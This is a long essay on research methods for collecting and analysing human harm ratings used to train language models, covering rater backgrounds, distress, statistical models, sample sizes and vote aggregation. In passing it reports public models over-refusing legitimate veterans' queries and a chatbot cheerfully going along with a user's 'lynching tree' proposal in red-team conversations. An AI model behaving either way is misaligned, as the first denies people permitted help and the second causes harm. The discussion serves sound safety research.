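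One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood only wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor and then gossips about him to a friend. An outsider might never have thought of that scene. But Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so the study cannot show that insiders find more problems, or different ones.

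Veterans can also find the opposite fault, where models refuse too much. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes 221 queries that US Army veterans wrote and considered legitimate, which public models often refused to answer.

A sensible plan would have every red-teamer work through the same list of topics on force, then spend part of the session on anything they liked. The assigned topics would make groups from different backgrounds comparable, and the free part would show what each group thinks to ask. People from all backgrounds should then rate all the prompts, and the designer should record who wrote each one.

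### WarBias as a worked case

Makovska and colleagues built *WarBias*, the Ukrainian benchmark from November 2026, from 120 stereotypes about veterans and displaced people, such as the claim that displaced people damage rented homes. They turned these into 1,007 sets of three sentences, in which one sentence expresses the stereotype, one counters it, and one describes the same group doing something unrelated. Raters checked whether the sentences fit these descriptions. Seven of them also scored, from 0 to 100, how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each stereotype.

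Of the 34 raters who answered the background survey, 24 were aged 18 to 24, and 20 lived in Lviv, a city in western Ukraine far from the front line. Ten reported a connection with displaced people or veterans. Six of them mentioned displacement and five mentioned veteran status, so one mentioned both. Makovska and colleagues had not specifically recruited either group, and they list this as a limitation.

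The limitation matters less for checking sentences, because most fluent speakers of Ukrainian can tell whether a sentence counters a claim or merely changes the subject. Rating severity involves values about particular people, so the makeup of the pool could matter a lot. If the seven severity raters resembled the 34 who answered the survey, about two had any connection with the groups in question, possibly through a relative.

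Each stereotype received only two severity scores, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points for 19 of the 120 stereotypes. Stereotypes about displaced people averaged 62, compared with 57 for those about veterans. A rater pool with more veterans might have reversed that order.

Makovska and colleagues consulted two outside sociologists, one of whom specialised in veterans, but someone who studies veterans may not see things as a veteran does. They also removed stereotypes tied to the politics of the war, such as those about whether service was more legitimate in some periods than in others. These were probably the items on which raters' loyalties would have mattered most.

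The recruitment notice advised people sensitive to these topics not to join. That was considerate, but it presumably discouraged some of the veterans and displaced people whose views were missing. An alternative would have been to recruit both groups through their own associations and ask them only for severity scores. They would then have read 120 short claims, and the student volunteers could still have checked the thousand sets of sentences.

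### What to ask raters about their past

The questions below would separate the experiences that the research on attitudes suggests are worth separating:

| Subject | What to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Which force, roughly which years, what level of rank, and whether the rater volunteered | Long-serving officers and other veterans can hold opposite views |
| Role | Main job, and whether the rater spent more than a year in a combat role | Many people in a war zone never fight |
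| Combat | Which events on a short list the rater experienced, such as exchanging fire or seeing someone die | Veterans with many such experiences may differ from those with few |
| Displacement | Whether fighting ever drove the rater from home, and when | Civilians can have more exposure to war than soldiers |
| Loss | Whether wartime violence injured the rater and, separately, whether it killed or injured someone close | *WarBias* combined raters' own experience with that of people close to them |
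| Allegiance | Which side, if any, the rater sympathises with | Nationality may not reveal it |

Most of these questions should come after the ratings. Munir and colleagues found that people rated posts as more harmful after a conversation about their own connection to the subject, so a questionnaire about combat might change the judgements that follow it. If the designer needs to recruit veterans, she can ask the single question about service some days before the ratings and the rest afterwards.

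Some answers could put a rater in danger. A person who fought for a rebel group might face prosecution, and one who admits sympathy for the enemy might face worse. It is safer to use tick-boxes instead of written stories, and ranges of years instead of exact dates. The form should never include questions about the name of a unit or whether the rater killed anyone. Every question needs a "prefer not to say" option that doesn't affect pay.

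A designer also needs to link raters' survey answers to their ratings without attaching names to either. An anonymous survey, like the one for *WarBias*, protects people but normally prevents the designer from checking whether veterans rated differently. Giving each rater a random code solves this if the designer stores the list linking codes to names separately and eventually destroys it.

Raters on small teams are hard to anonymize. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three raters per country and described each team as a whole to avoid identifying anyone. But it mentions that exactly one member of the Nigerian team was in their forties, and a colleague could probably identify that person. The background questions were voluntary, and eight of the nine raters answered them. The researchers filled in the ninth rater's characteristics from their own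 knowledge, which would be a bad precedent for questions about military service.

*Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026) suggests checking for such problems before releasing data by asking people outside the project to try to identify the participants. For a data set like this one, they might search for a former medic of a certain age in a certain city. If they can find her, the designer should merge categories or withhold the background answers.

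### Consent and protection from distress

Raters can consent to violent material only if they know it is coming, which depends largely on who designed the task. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers and found no shared standard for warnings. Designers relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, and often learned of harm only from indirect signs after the work ended. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data.

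Recruitment platforms and ethics boards only partly protect raters. Prolific, a recruitment platform, prompts designers to declare disturbing content, while Amazon's Mechanical Turk offers less guidance. University ethics boards review research, but a company that collects ratings for its own product may face no outside review. *WarBias* had no formal review because its university has no board for such studies. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which hired four part-time workers to label potentially toxic text, obtained two approvals and had every worker sign a consent form.

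Even a short session carries risk. In Kim and colleagues' study, distress rose sharply over the 45 minutes (d = 1.08, meaning that the average rise was slightly larger than the typical variation in that rise between people). Participants' self-esteem did not change significantly, but they came away thinking that others had a lower opinion of their group. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, whose reactions worried them. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and participants described a sense of purpose in protecting others like them.

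Cheboi and colleagues saw the same mix of reactions over a longer period. Several raters, particularly the Sudanese, found the work heavier than they had expected, while others looked forward to the next batch. Designers shouldn't assume that people who have lived through violence want to be kept away from the subject, but these raters do need an easy way to opt out.

Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time with full pay, had researchers trained in counselling watch for distress, and ended with a rest and a debriefing. The raters for *ALTO* had training in recognising trauma before they began. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours a day, regular breaks and meetings where raters can raise problems. Raters in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) said that mixing in positive material also helped. Other common protections, such as blurring pictures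 or muting sound, do not help someone reading a description of torture.

Screening out applicants who show signs of trauma protects them but changes the sample. Kim and colleagues excluded seven of their 117 applicants for this reason. The share would presumably be much higher among war survivors, and the screen would exclude those whom the war had affected most. The designer should still keep the screen, and report how many people it removed so that nobody mistakes the remaining raters for typical survivors.

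### Whether the job itself changes ratings

Raters are exposed to violent material at work, and this could change how they rate. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which moderators and similar workers developed trauma symptoms or changed their beliefs. In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) describe emotional numbing among people who label hate speech, but they reviewed other literature because they lacked ethical approval to interview raters.

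Numbing would presumably lower harm scores over time. Trauma could raise them, since it can make people more alert to threats. The two effects could cancel out in the average score.

Such drift could easily look like an effect of background. Suppose civilians have been rating violent answers for two months when a group of veterans joins. If the work has numbed the civilians, the veterans will seem unusually strict. Both groups should therefore start at the same time and see similar amounts of violent material.

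Repeating items is a direct way to check whether a rater's judgments change. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), one person judged 100 clips, 20 of which reappeared, unmarked, at least 20 items later. This measured consistency within about six hours of work. To detect drift, a designer could repeat some items after several weeks, when raters have probably forgotten their first answers. She should compare each person's two scores rather than the group averages, because the most distressed raters may have quit by then, which would lower the average score even if nobody had changed.

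She should also give the repeated items to some new raters at each date. If long-serving raters' scores fall while newcomers' scores stay level, the work is the likely cause. If both fall, something in the news may have changed everyone's view. The order of items also matters. In the first round of *WarBias*, all raters rated the same items in the same order, so any fatigue would have affected the same items. For the second round, Makovska and colleagues built an application that varied the order and recorded the position and time of every answer.

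## Testing whether background shifts a set of ratings

If a designer hires veterans and civilians as raters, and the veterans score answers about torture as less harmful, their military service might explain the difference. But most veterans are men, so gender might explain it too. The veterans may also have happened to get milder answers, or a few of them may be unusually lenient. Statistical analysis can account for some of these possibilities afterwards, but others are easy to rule out only before the rating starts.

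### Decisions to make before the rating starts

The designer should first write down what she expects for each type of question, because the research on attitudes supports different predictions for each. For questions about a particular enemy, such as the strike prompt, she should mainly compare raters who sympathise with opposite sides, and expect a large gap. For questions about force in general, such as the torture prompt, she might predict that American veterans will be slightly more permissive than civilians. For questions of fact, such as the hospital prompt, she has no basis for predicting a gap in either direction, and she should compare how often each group is right rather than their average scores.

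She should also decide how small a gap would still matter, because training can widen a small one. If raters overall split evenly between two answers, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation means that about 52% of one group and 48% of the other prefer the permissive answer. With β at 10, a model that started out balanced would give the permissive answer 69% of the time after training on the first group alone, and 31% of the time after training on the second alone.

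All groups should rate the same items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four collections of ratings of harmful language and found an apparent effect of religion that arose because the groups had not rated the same items. Comments full of slang and misspellings had happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. If there are too many items for everyone to rate, the designer can assign them at random within each group.

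Small teams make this problem worse. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people labelled batches of political arguments using the same guidelines. Reliability ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, mainly because different people had rated different batches. If two veterans had rated one batch and two civilians another, researchers could easily have mistaken those personal differences for an effect of service.

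The designer should have raters' service on record before they start rating, even though the detailed questions about combat or loss come afterwards. She should also decide in advance how she will use all the answers. If she chooses what counts as "combat" after seeing the ratings, she can probably find a definition that produces a gap.

Rules for removing careless raters also need to be set early, because they can remove people who simply disagree with the others. Pandita and colleagues tried a quality score that measures how far each rater agrees with the others. In one sample, it excluded 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 independents. That may partly reflect how many Republicans were in the sample, but a test for group differences shouldn't exclude people because their ratings differ. Failed attention checks and impossibly fast answers are safer grounds for exclusion, and the designer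 should report how many people she excluded from each group.

### A model of one rating

The simplest analysis would compare the average of all the veterans' ratings with the average of all the civilians'. This treats fifty ratings from one veteran as if they came from fifty veterans. A mixed model avoids the mistake by giving each rater and each item a term of its own:

y_ij = μ + δg_i + γx_i + u_i + v_j + d_j g_i + ε_ij

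- y_ij is the harm score that rater i gives to item j.
- μ is the average score from a civilian man, which serves as the starting point.
- g_i is 1 for a veteran and 0 for a civilian, so δ is the average gap between veterans and civilians.
- x_i is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so γ is the average gap between women and men. A real analysis would have similar terms for age and education.
- u_i is how much harsher or more lenient rater i is than other people of the same background and gender.
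- v_j is how much more or less harmful item j seems than the average item.
- d_j is how far the gap between veterans and civilians on item j departs from the average gap, δ.
- ε_ij is whatever remains, including the rater's particular opinion of that item and any momentary carelessness.

The model assumes that u, v, d and ε each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve. The designer can fit the model separately to each type of question.

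Leaving out u, the term for each rater, can make weak evidence look very strong. Maurer and colleagues re-ran an earlier analysis of how offensive 262 people found Reddit comments. Without the term, Black raters scored the comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.045, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was about 0.00004. With the term, the gap was 0.19 points, but the standard error was 0.16 and the probability rose to 0.24. None of the group differences that were significant in the original analysis remained significant with the term included. The estimated gaps hardly changed, but 262 people were too few to tell whether the groups differed, however many comments each person rated.

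Leaving out d can hide a real difference. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted mixed models to 252 raters' judgements of 1,340 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Race alone made no clear difference on average. But in one conversation the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along with it. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and each percentage comes from about 25 people, so it says little about how common such items are. A wide spread in d would be the sign that they are common. (Homan and colleagues describe a term of this kind, but neither of their two final models includes it. One of the two instead lets raters differ in how strongly they react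 to severe conversations.)

The formula needs adapting when raters choose from a few labels. Homan and colleagues coded "safe" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. They assumed that each rater has a hidden, continuous sense of how unsafe a conversation is, and estimated the two cut-off points at which the label changes. This treats "unsure" as a medium degree of harm. On the hospital prompt, "unsure" would more likely mean that the rater doesn't know the rule, so the designer should count those answers separately.

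### How many raters the test needs

To estimate the size of the study, set aside the differences between items, which cancel out when both groups rate the same ones. Let the remaining variance be 1, of which 0.25 lies between raters (the spread of u) and 0.75 is left over (the spread of ε). If each rater scores m items, then

raters needed per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.75/m) / gap²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives these numbers:

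| Items per rater | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,568 |
| 5 | 628 |
| 20 | 451 |
| 50 | 416 |
| No limit | 392 |

Having each rater score more items averages out momentary lapses but not general harshness, so items beyond about 20 per rater add little. The figure of 0.25 is an assumption but seems realistic. If it is right, and raters score about 50 items each, leaving out the rater term should make standard errors too small by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.25), or about 3.6. The standard error grew by the same factor in Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis, where people had rated about 50 comments each.

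Finding 416 veterans is the hard part. If veterans make up 6% of the pool (an illustrative figure, slightly below their share of American adults), the designer would have to recruit about 6,900 people. She can reduce that number by making the groups unequal, since civilians are easy to find. Using 260 veterans and 1,040 civilians gives the same precision as 416 of each, and she should be able to find the 260 by giving about 4,300 people a one-question screening survey. If she skips the survey and has everyone she recruits do the rating, she needs about 3,700 people, about 220 of whom will be veterans.

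These figures assume that the gap is the same on every item. If d varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.2, five items are too few, however many raters she recruits, because the average gap on those five would typically be about 0.09 away from the average across all such items. With 50 items, she would need about 1,100 raters in each group. With 200 items, of which each rater scores a random 50, she would need about 500. So she should write many prompts about torture, though she gains little by asking each rater to judge all of them.

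### A gap with no effect of service

In DIVE, the study of harmful images, women's harm scores were roughly 0.18 standard deviations higher than men's. Now take a pool in which 90% of the veterans and 45% of the other raters are men. These shares are illustrative. Women make up 10% of the first group and 55% of the second, so even if service has no effect on anyone, the veterans' average will be lower by

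(0.55 − 0.10) × 0.18 = 0.08 standard deviations

In a study with 416 raters in each group and 50 items per rater, this gap would be statistically significant about 61% of the time. Adding γ to the model fixes the problem by comparing veterans with civilians of the same gender. Rastogi and colleagues similarly adjusted each comparison in DIVE for the raters' other demographic traits and the topic of the image. However, a group of 416 veterans would include only about 42 women, so the adjusted result would mostly describe men.

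Gender and age are safe to adjust for, because service can't have changed them. Service may have changed politics and income, so the designer should report the results with and without adjusting for them. Selection could still explain any remaining gap.

To predict how a team of veterans will rate, the designer should use the unadjusted gap. If nine in ten of them are men, the prediction should include the effect of their gender.

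### Telling apart the reasons for a gap

If the gap survives, veterans and civilians might be using the scale differently, reading the question differently, or bringing different knowledge, values or loyalties to it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, recommend diagnosing the source of a problem before trying to correct it. They found that teams usually look only at how far raters agree, and agreement doesn't show whether the ratings measure the right thing. Each of the possible explanations for a gap predicts a different result when the designer changes the task:

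| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the scale | Add items unrelated to force | The same gap appears on those items |
| Reading of the question | Give a random half of each group clearer instructions | The gap is smaller in that half |
| Knowledge | Show everyone the relevant rule or facts | The gap shrinks afterwards |
| Loyalty | Swap the names of the two armies | The gap changes direction |
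| Values | Make all of these changes | The gap remains throughout |

The first check uses anchor items, which the designer has good reason to think both groups see alike. Answers about a kitchen fire or a careless driver might work. If veterans score those 0.3 points lower than civilians, and answers about torture 0.5 points lower, then only 0.2 points are specific to torture. Anchors should range from harmless to very harmful, because some people avoid the ends of a scale. They shouldn't all involve injuries, since veterans may really find injuries less shocking.

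When raters only mark an answer as harmful or not, a Rasch model does the same job. It gives the probability that rater i will mark item j as

1 / (1 + exp(−(t_i − h_j)))

where t_i is the rater's general tendency to apply the label and h_j is how hard it is to get that item labelled. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used Rasch models to estimate people's tendency to see hate speech in posts about different social groups. A designer could estimate each rater's tendency on the anchors and again on answers about torture, then compare the two. The test of response patterns in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* is a more formal version of the same check.

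Having raters choose between two answers mostly removes the effect of leniency, because a lenient rater is lenient about both. This is one reason to test for background effects with the same kind of choices that will train the model.

The designer can check how raters read the question by asking some of them what they thought they were judging. A rater who gives a low score to a sensible answer about torture may be objecting to the user who asked. Harvey and colleagues also distinguish unclear instructions from items that lack necessary information, and the strike prompt may be one of those items. If it omits who was in the building, clearer instructions won't help, and raters will guess based on what they have heard elsewhere.

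The check for knowledge can take far fewer raters if the same people rate before and after reading a short summary of the law. Each rater could score 25 items, read the summary, and then score 25 similar items. Her general harshness affects both sets equally, so it drops out of the comparison. If the summary affects people in the same group to a similar degree, about 95 raters in each group are enough to detect a change of 0.1 in the gap. Showing the summary to only half of each group and comparing the halves would take about 1,660. The designer should randomise which set of items comes first, in case one set is harder.

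Swapping the armies in an account of a strike is the most direct test for loyalty. Hanson and Knuppe similarly varied which party the protesters in their stories supported. Each rater should see only one version of a strike, because people who notice the swap may try to look consistent. The method works best with invented incidents, because changing the names in an account of a real strike makes it false, and well-informed raters will notice.

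### Repeat ratings and written reasons

Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement is steady opinion. Suppose that, with differences between items removed, raters' first and second scores for the same items have a correlation of 0.6. Then 60% of the variance is stable. If 25% of the variance is general harshness, 35% comes from raters' lasting opinions about particular items, and 40% is noise. Noise alone doesn't create a gap between groups, but it can hide one. If the veterans are more tired than the civilians, their scores may also drift towards the middle of the scale, making their views seem milder than they are.

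Few researchers make this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported it. When they interviewed people about their own projects, one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two ratings.

Second ratings can differ from first ones for reasons other than noise. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two raters scored 250 texts again, and their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than either rater's new scores did with her own old ones. They changed their scores most on the texts they had originally disagreed about most. They may have come to understand the task in the same way, in which case much of the original disagreement was about the task rather than the texts.

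Raters' written reasons can help distinguish knowledge from values. Munir and colleagues had two people sort 240 explanations by what each rater treated as evidence, such as a personal episode, membership of a group, an abstract principle or the literal wording. The two agreed closely on whether an explanation drew on the rater's own position (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For answers about force, a designer could add categories for legal rules and for which side acted. The sorters shouldn't know which raters are veterans.

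People often misjudge their own reasons, so a rater's explanation is weaker evidence than a change in their ratings. Writing an explanation may also change how the rater judges the next item. It is probably best to ask for reasons on only a few items, at the end of the session.

### Inferring raters' policies from their ratings

Oesterling and colleagues developed the "annotator policy model" to study raters' reasoning without asking them to explain it. Each model is a short set of rules that predicts which texts a particular rater will call unsafe. The researchers had an AI model list the words and phrases in a large data set that mattered to safety, then merged these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marked which concepts each text contained, usually about ten. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels, using one version in which each concept adds some weight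 towards "unsafe" and another in which a text is unsafe if it contains certain combinations of concepts.

They tested the method on AI raters whose policies they knew. They told one to treat content about weapons as safe and another to treat content about drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed the difference. They also edited texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly made a rater object. In most cases the rater's new verdict matched the prediction, which suggests that the rules had often identified something the rater was responding to.

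Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to ratings of 350 chatbot conversations from the collection that Homan and colleagues had analysed. Some raters had misread the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply. They called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions didn't say whether that was acceptable, so these raters had found a gap in the policy.

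Other differences between groups looked more like differences in values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Raters aged roughly 28 to 43 tended to call this unsafe, while older raters more often accepted it.

For the strike prompt, the list of concepts could include which army acted, whether civilians died, and whether there was a warning. If the rules for one group of raters penalize answers that excuse civilian deaths caused by army A but not those that excuse deaths caused by army B, that would be good evidence of loyalty. If none of the rules involve the army, the group is more likely to be applying a principle.

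Each person in that data set rated all 350 conversations, but a designer with only 50 ratings per person may be able to infer rules only for whole groups. Oesterling and colleagues based their group rules on each group's majority vote, which hides disagreement among its members. The rules can also only make a text count as less safe, so it would be hard to use them to represent a veteran who accepts a description of an attack because it explains the legal limits. Oesterling and colleagues say the method shows who disagrees about what, "but not why". Someone might object to an answer about checkpoints because she values civilians' lives more highly or because she once saw a checkpoint go wrong.

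*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes a related method that looks for differences in meaning instead of using a fixed list of concepts. It analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour. White raters gave slightly higher hate-speech scores on average than raters of colour. Both groups reacted to open hostility, but raters of colour were more sensitive to remarks whose meaning depended on context. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated every rating as independent, so its very small p-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

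### Many tests, and tests that find nothing

A designer who asks about six kinds of experience and compares ratings on three types of question runs 18 tests. If none of the experiences matters and the tests are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues calculated how cohesive 41 overlapping groups of raters were. Twelve results were significant on their own, but only three remained so after a correction for the number of tests.

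They used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / (number of tests). Every result up to the last one that passes is accepted, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries to about 5%. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests is simpler and stricter. With one main test for each of the three types of question, that would raise the number of raters needed per group from 416 to about 555. The designer can call her other comparisons exploratory and check any interesting ones on new raters.

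Even with a large sample, it is worth checking whether effects hold for new raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 raters into two halves that had judged the same comments. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. The only personal trait that had an effect by itself in both halves was how much importance raters placed on protecting others from harm, which is a value rather than a demographic category.

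A shuffling test is a useful check on the model's assumptions. The designer randomly reassigns the label "veteran" among the raters, keeping the number of veterans of each gender fixed, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand shuffles, she knows how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. Pandita and colleagues used tests of this kind to judge whether political groups were unusually cohesive.

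If the test finds no significant gap, the range of plausible values is more informative than the lack of significance. With 416 raters in each group and 50 items each, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so an estimate of 0.02 would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from −0.05 to 0.09. That range would rule out a gap as large as 0.14, the size implied by the average effect of exposure to war on hostility, but would not show that the groups are the same.

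To claim that two groups' ratings are practically the same, the designer has to say how small a gap she would ignore. Homan and colleagues treated effects of up to 0.05 as negligible and reported the probability that each effect was larger. The difference between men and women had an 89% chance of being in the direction they estimated, an 83% chance of exceeding 0.05, and a 38% chance of being large. These probabilities are much more useful than "not significant". But showing that a gap lies within 0.05 of zero would take about 1,800 raters in each group, even if the true gap were exactly zero. A gap of 0.05 is also not always negligible, because with β at 10 it could mean that a model gives the permissive answer 60% of the time after training on one group and 40% after training on the other.

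The average gap can also be near zero because some scores rise while others fall. When Munir and colleagues prompted people to think about their own experience, the average harm score for posts about gender hardly changed (2.94 without the prompting and 2.88 with it), but the scores varied more. The designer should therefore compare the spread of veterans' and civilians' scores as well as their averages, and look at the width of d.

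Finally, some raters may be in the wrong group. Munir and colleagues recruited 12 people as lacking direct experience of the religious issues in the posts, but five of them later said they had it. If 5 in 12 of the "unexposed" raters in a study of war had in fact lived through violence, the measured gap between the groups would be 58% of the true one. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 would then have about a 37% chance.

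## Combining raters who disagree, and what the trained model learns

In an invented example, 70% of veterans and 45% of other raters prefer answer A to answer B on the torture prompt. A gets 47.5% of the votes if a tenth of the raters are veterans, and 57.5% if half are. Each group's preferences stay the same, but the reward gap between A and B moves from −0.10 to +0.30, so the model ranks A above B instead of below it. This switch happens once veterans make up more than 20% of the raters.

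Those figures count every vote. A common alternative is to have several people judge each item and keep only the majority answer. Because this discards the losing side's votes, panels of five drawn at random from the half-veteran pool would choose A on about 64% of similar items. The reward gap then nearly doubles, to 0.57. The last column of this table shows how often a model that started out giving answer A half the time would give it when β, the weight on the reward scores, is 10.

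| Veterans among the raters | Votes used | Share for A | Reward gap | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Every vote | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 10% | Majority of five | 45% | −0.19 | 13% |
| 50% | Every vote | 57.5% | +0.30 | 95% |
| 50% | Majority of five | 64% | +0.57 | Over 99% |

Researchers call the rule for combining votes aggregation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that developers deal with disagreement in very different ways and often don't explain why in their technical reports.

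### Whether group differences reach the model

To test this, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated a model's answers to five prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and "emotional awareness", meaning how well the answer recognised the user's feelings. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. The model was uncensored and was sometimes given instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy, so raters had much to object to. About 85% of the time, people who rated the same answer gave it different scores.

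Some of this disagreement was associated with raters' backgrounds. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. Ratings did not differ significantly between Germany and the United States on any of the five qualities. This result is weak evidence about the strike prompt, because the two countries are allies and the prompts were about gender.

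Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on the ratings, using direct preference optimisation. For each comparison they trained one version of a model on one group's ratings and another version on an equal number from the contrasting group. These are the average differences, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Trained on ratings from | Compared with training on | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
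| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters | Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so differences between groups of raters can carry over into the trained model. Each of the three appeared only in the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not change toxicity.

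Shifts of 3.5 to 5 points are far smaller than the swings in the invented example. That example uses one pair of answers that split raters almost evenly, whereas Ali and colleagues averaged over many prompts, most of which probably had a clearer favorite. Real training also stops short of the theoretical optimum. The earlier calculations with β at 10 are therefore best read as showing what could happen on the most evenly split questions, not on typical ones.

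The results on emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Women saw more toxicity than men did, and training on their ratings produced less toxic models, as one would expect. But conservative and Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps these raters were easier to satisfy, so training on their ratings improved the models less. Or perhaps they valued something the models' scores did not measure. Those scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which Ali and colleagues checked against two human experts on only 50 answers, with 85% agreement. The researchers did not ask Black or conservative raters to score the models trained on their own groups' ratings, so the study doesn't show that those models served them worse.

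### How much disagreement to keep

Ali and colleagues also combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on each version:

| Ratings used | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

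Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that keeping it works about 53% better than a majority vote. Some of the difference could come from the amount of data, because keeping every rating provides 5,475 training examples, while a majority vote leaves at most 1,761. The unanimous version must have been much smaller still, at around 260 answers if raters disagreed about 85% of them. Ali and colleagues confirm that it had fewer examples but don't say how many. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence on whether training on agreement is bad.

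The number of ratings can't explain the whole difference, though, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all. The majority vote probably did badly because only about three people rated each answer, on a five-point scale. Three people will often give three different ratings, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so their majority rating was frequently one person's rating. Five raters choosing between two options can't tie, so a designer who collects choices between pairs shouldn't expect the same 53% benefit.

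Lower toxicity is also a goal most people share. There is no similar agreement on how a model's views on torture should change, so a similar experiment on the torture prompt could show that two rules produce different models, but not which model is better.

Dropping disputed items also makes a model look better than it is. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) used 11,021 Turkish tweets, including 2,873 about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and 2,033 about Greece. Three people labelled each tweet. A model trained only on unanimously labelled tweets scored 88.0 out of 100 at spotting hate speech in other unanimously labelled tweets, but 73.2 when the test also included tweets with a clear majority and some dissent. Adding majority-labelled tweets to the training data raised the second score to 83.2.

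That test counted the majority's label as correct, so a high score doesn't show that the model works well for the minority. Dehghan and colleagues describe Turkey as generally pro-Palestinian, and a majority of Turkish raters might well share that sympathy. Keeping only unanimous items would be even worse for a data set about war, because it would remove nearly every version of the strike prompt. The model's answers would then depend on what it had learned from other data.

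Training on majority labels can also make a model overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found this on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, although it tested only one data set and one family of models. It also warns that when three raters split two to one, nobody can tell whether the dissenter holds different values or misread the post.

Removing unreliable raters can change the verdicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a simulation of five-person majority votes on whether answers were harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The less consistent raters were also more permissive, so a designer who drops them makes the data stricter. If tired veterans were both inconsistent and permissive, she could remove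 a difference between groups while thinking she had removed only noise.

### Pooling and reweighting

The simplest rule is to pool every vote. If group u makes up a share η_u of the votes and prefers answer A with probability p_u, the pooled share is

P = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns exactly this average, whether or not the designer intended it. They also prove that the reward model must then miss each distinctive group's own preferences by at least

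ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the votes, ε is how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups, and D is a constant that depends on how the model represents text. Small groups with unusual views therefore fare worst.

They illustrated this with raters simulated by GPT-4, an AI model. When the two groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by the group that would later be the minority. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy for it fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the majority stayed at about 72% once it outnumbered the other group. Most of the minority's drop had occurred by two to one, so a designer shouldn't assume that having a third of the pool protects a group.

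Pooling works well when raters mostly agree or when the pool already resembles the people she wants to represent. If it doesn't, she can multiply each group's votes by

weight = share of the target population / share of the raters

Suppose half her raters are veterans and the target is American adults, of whom 7% are veterans. Each veteran's vote gets a weight of 0.07 / 0.5, or 0.14, and each non-veteran's vote gets 0.93 / 0.5, or 1.86. In the invented example, this lowers A's share from 57.5% to 46.8%, so B is preferred again.

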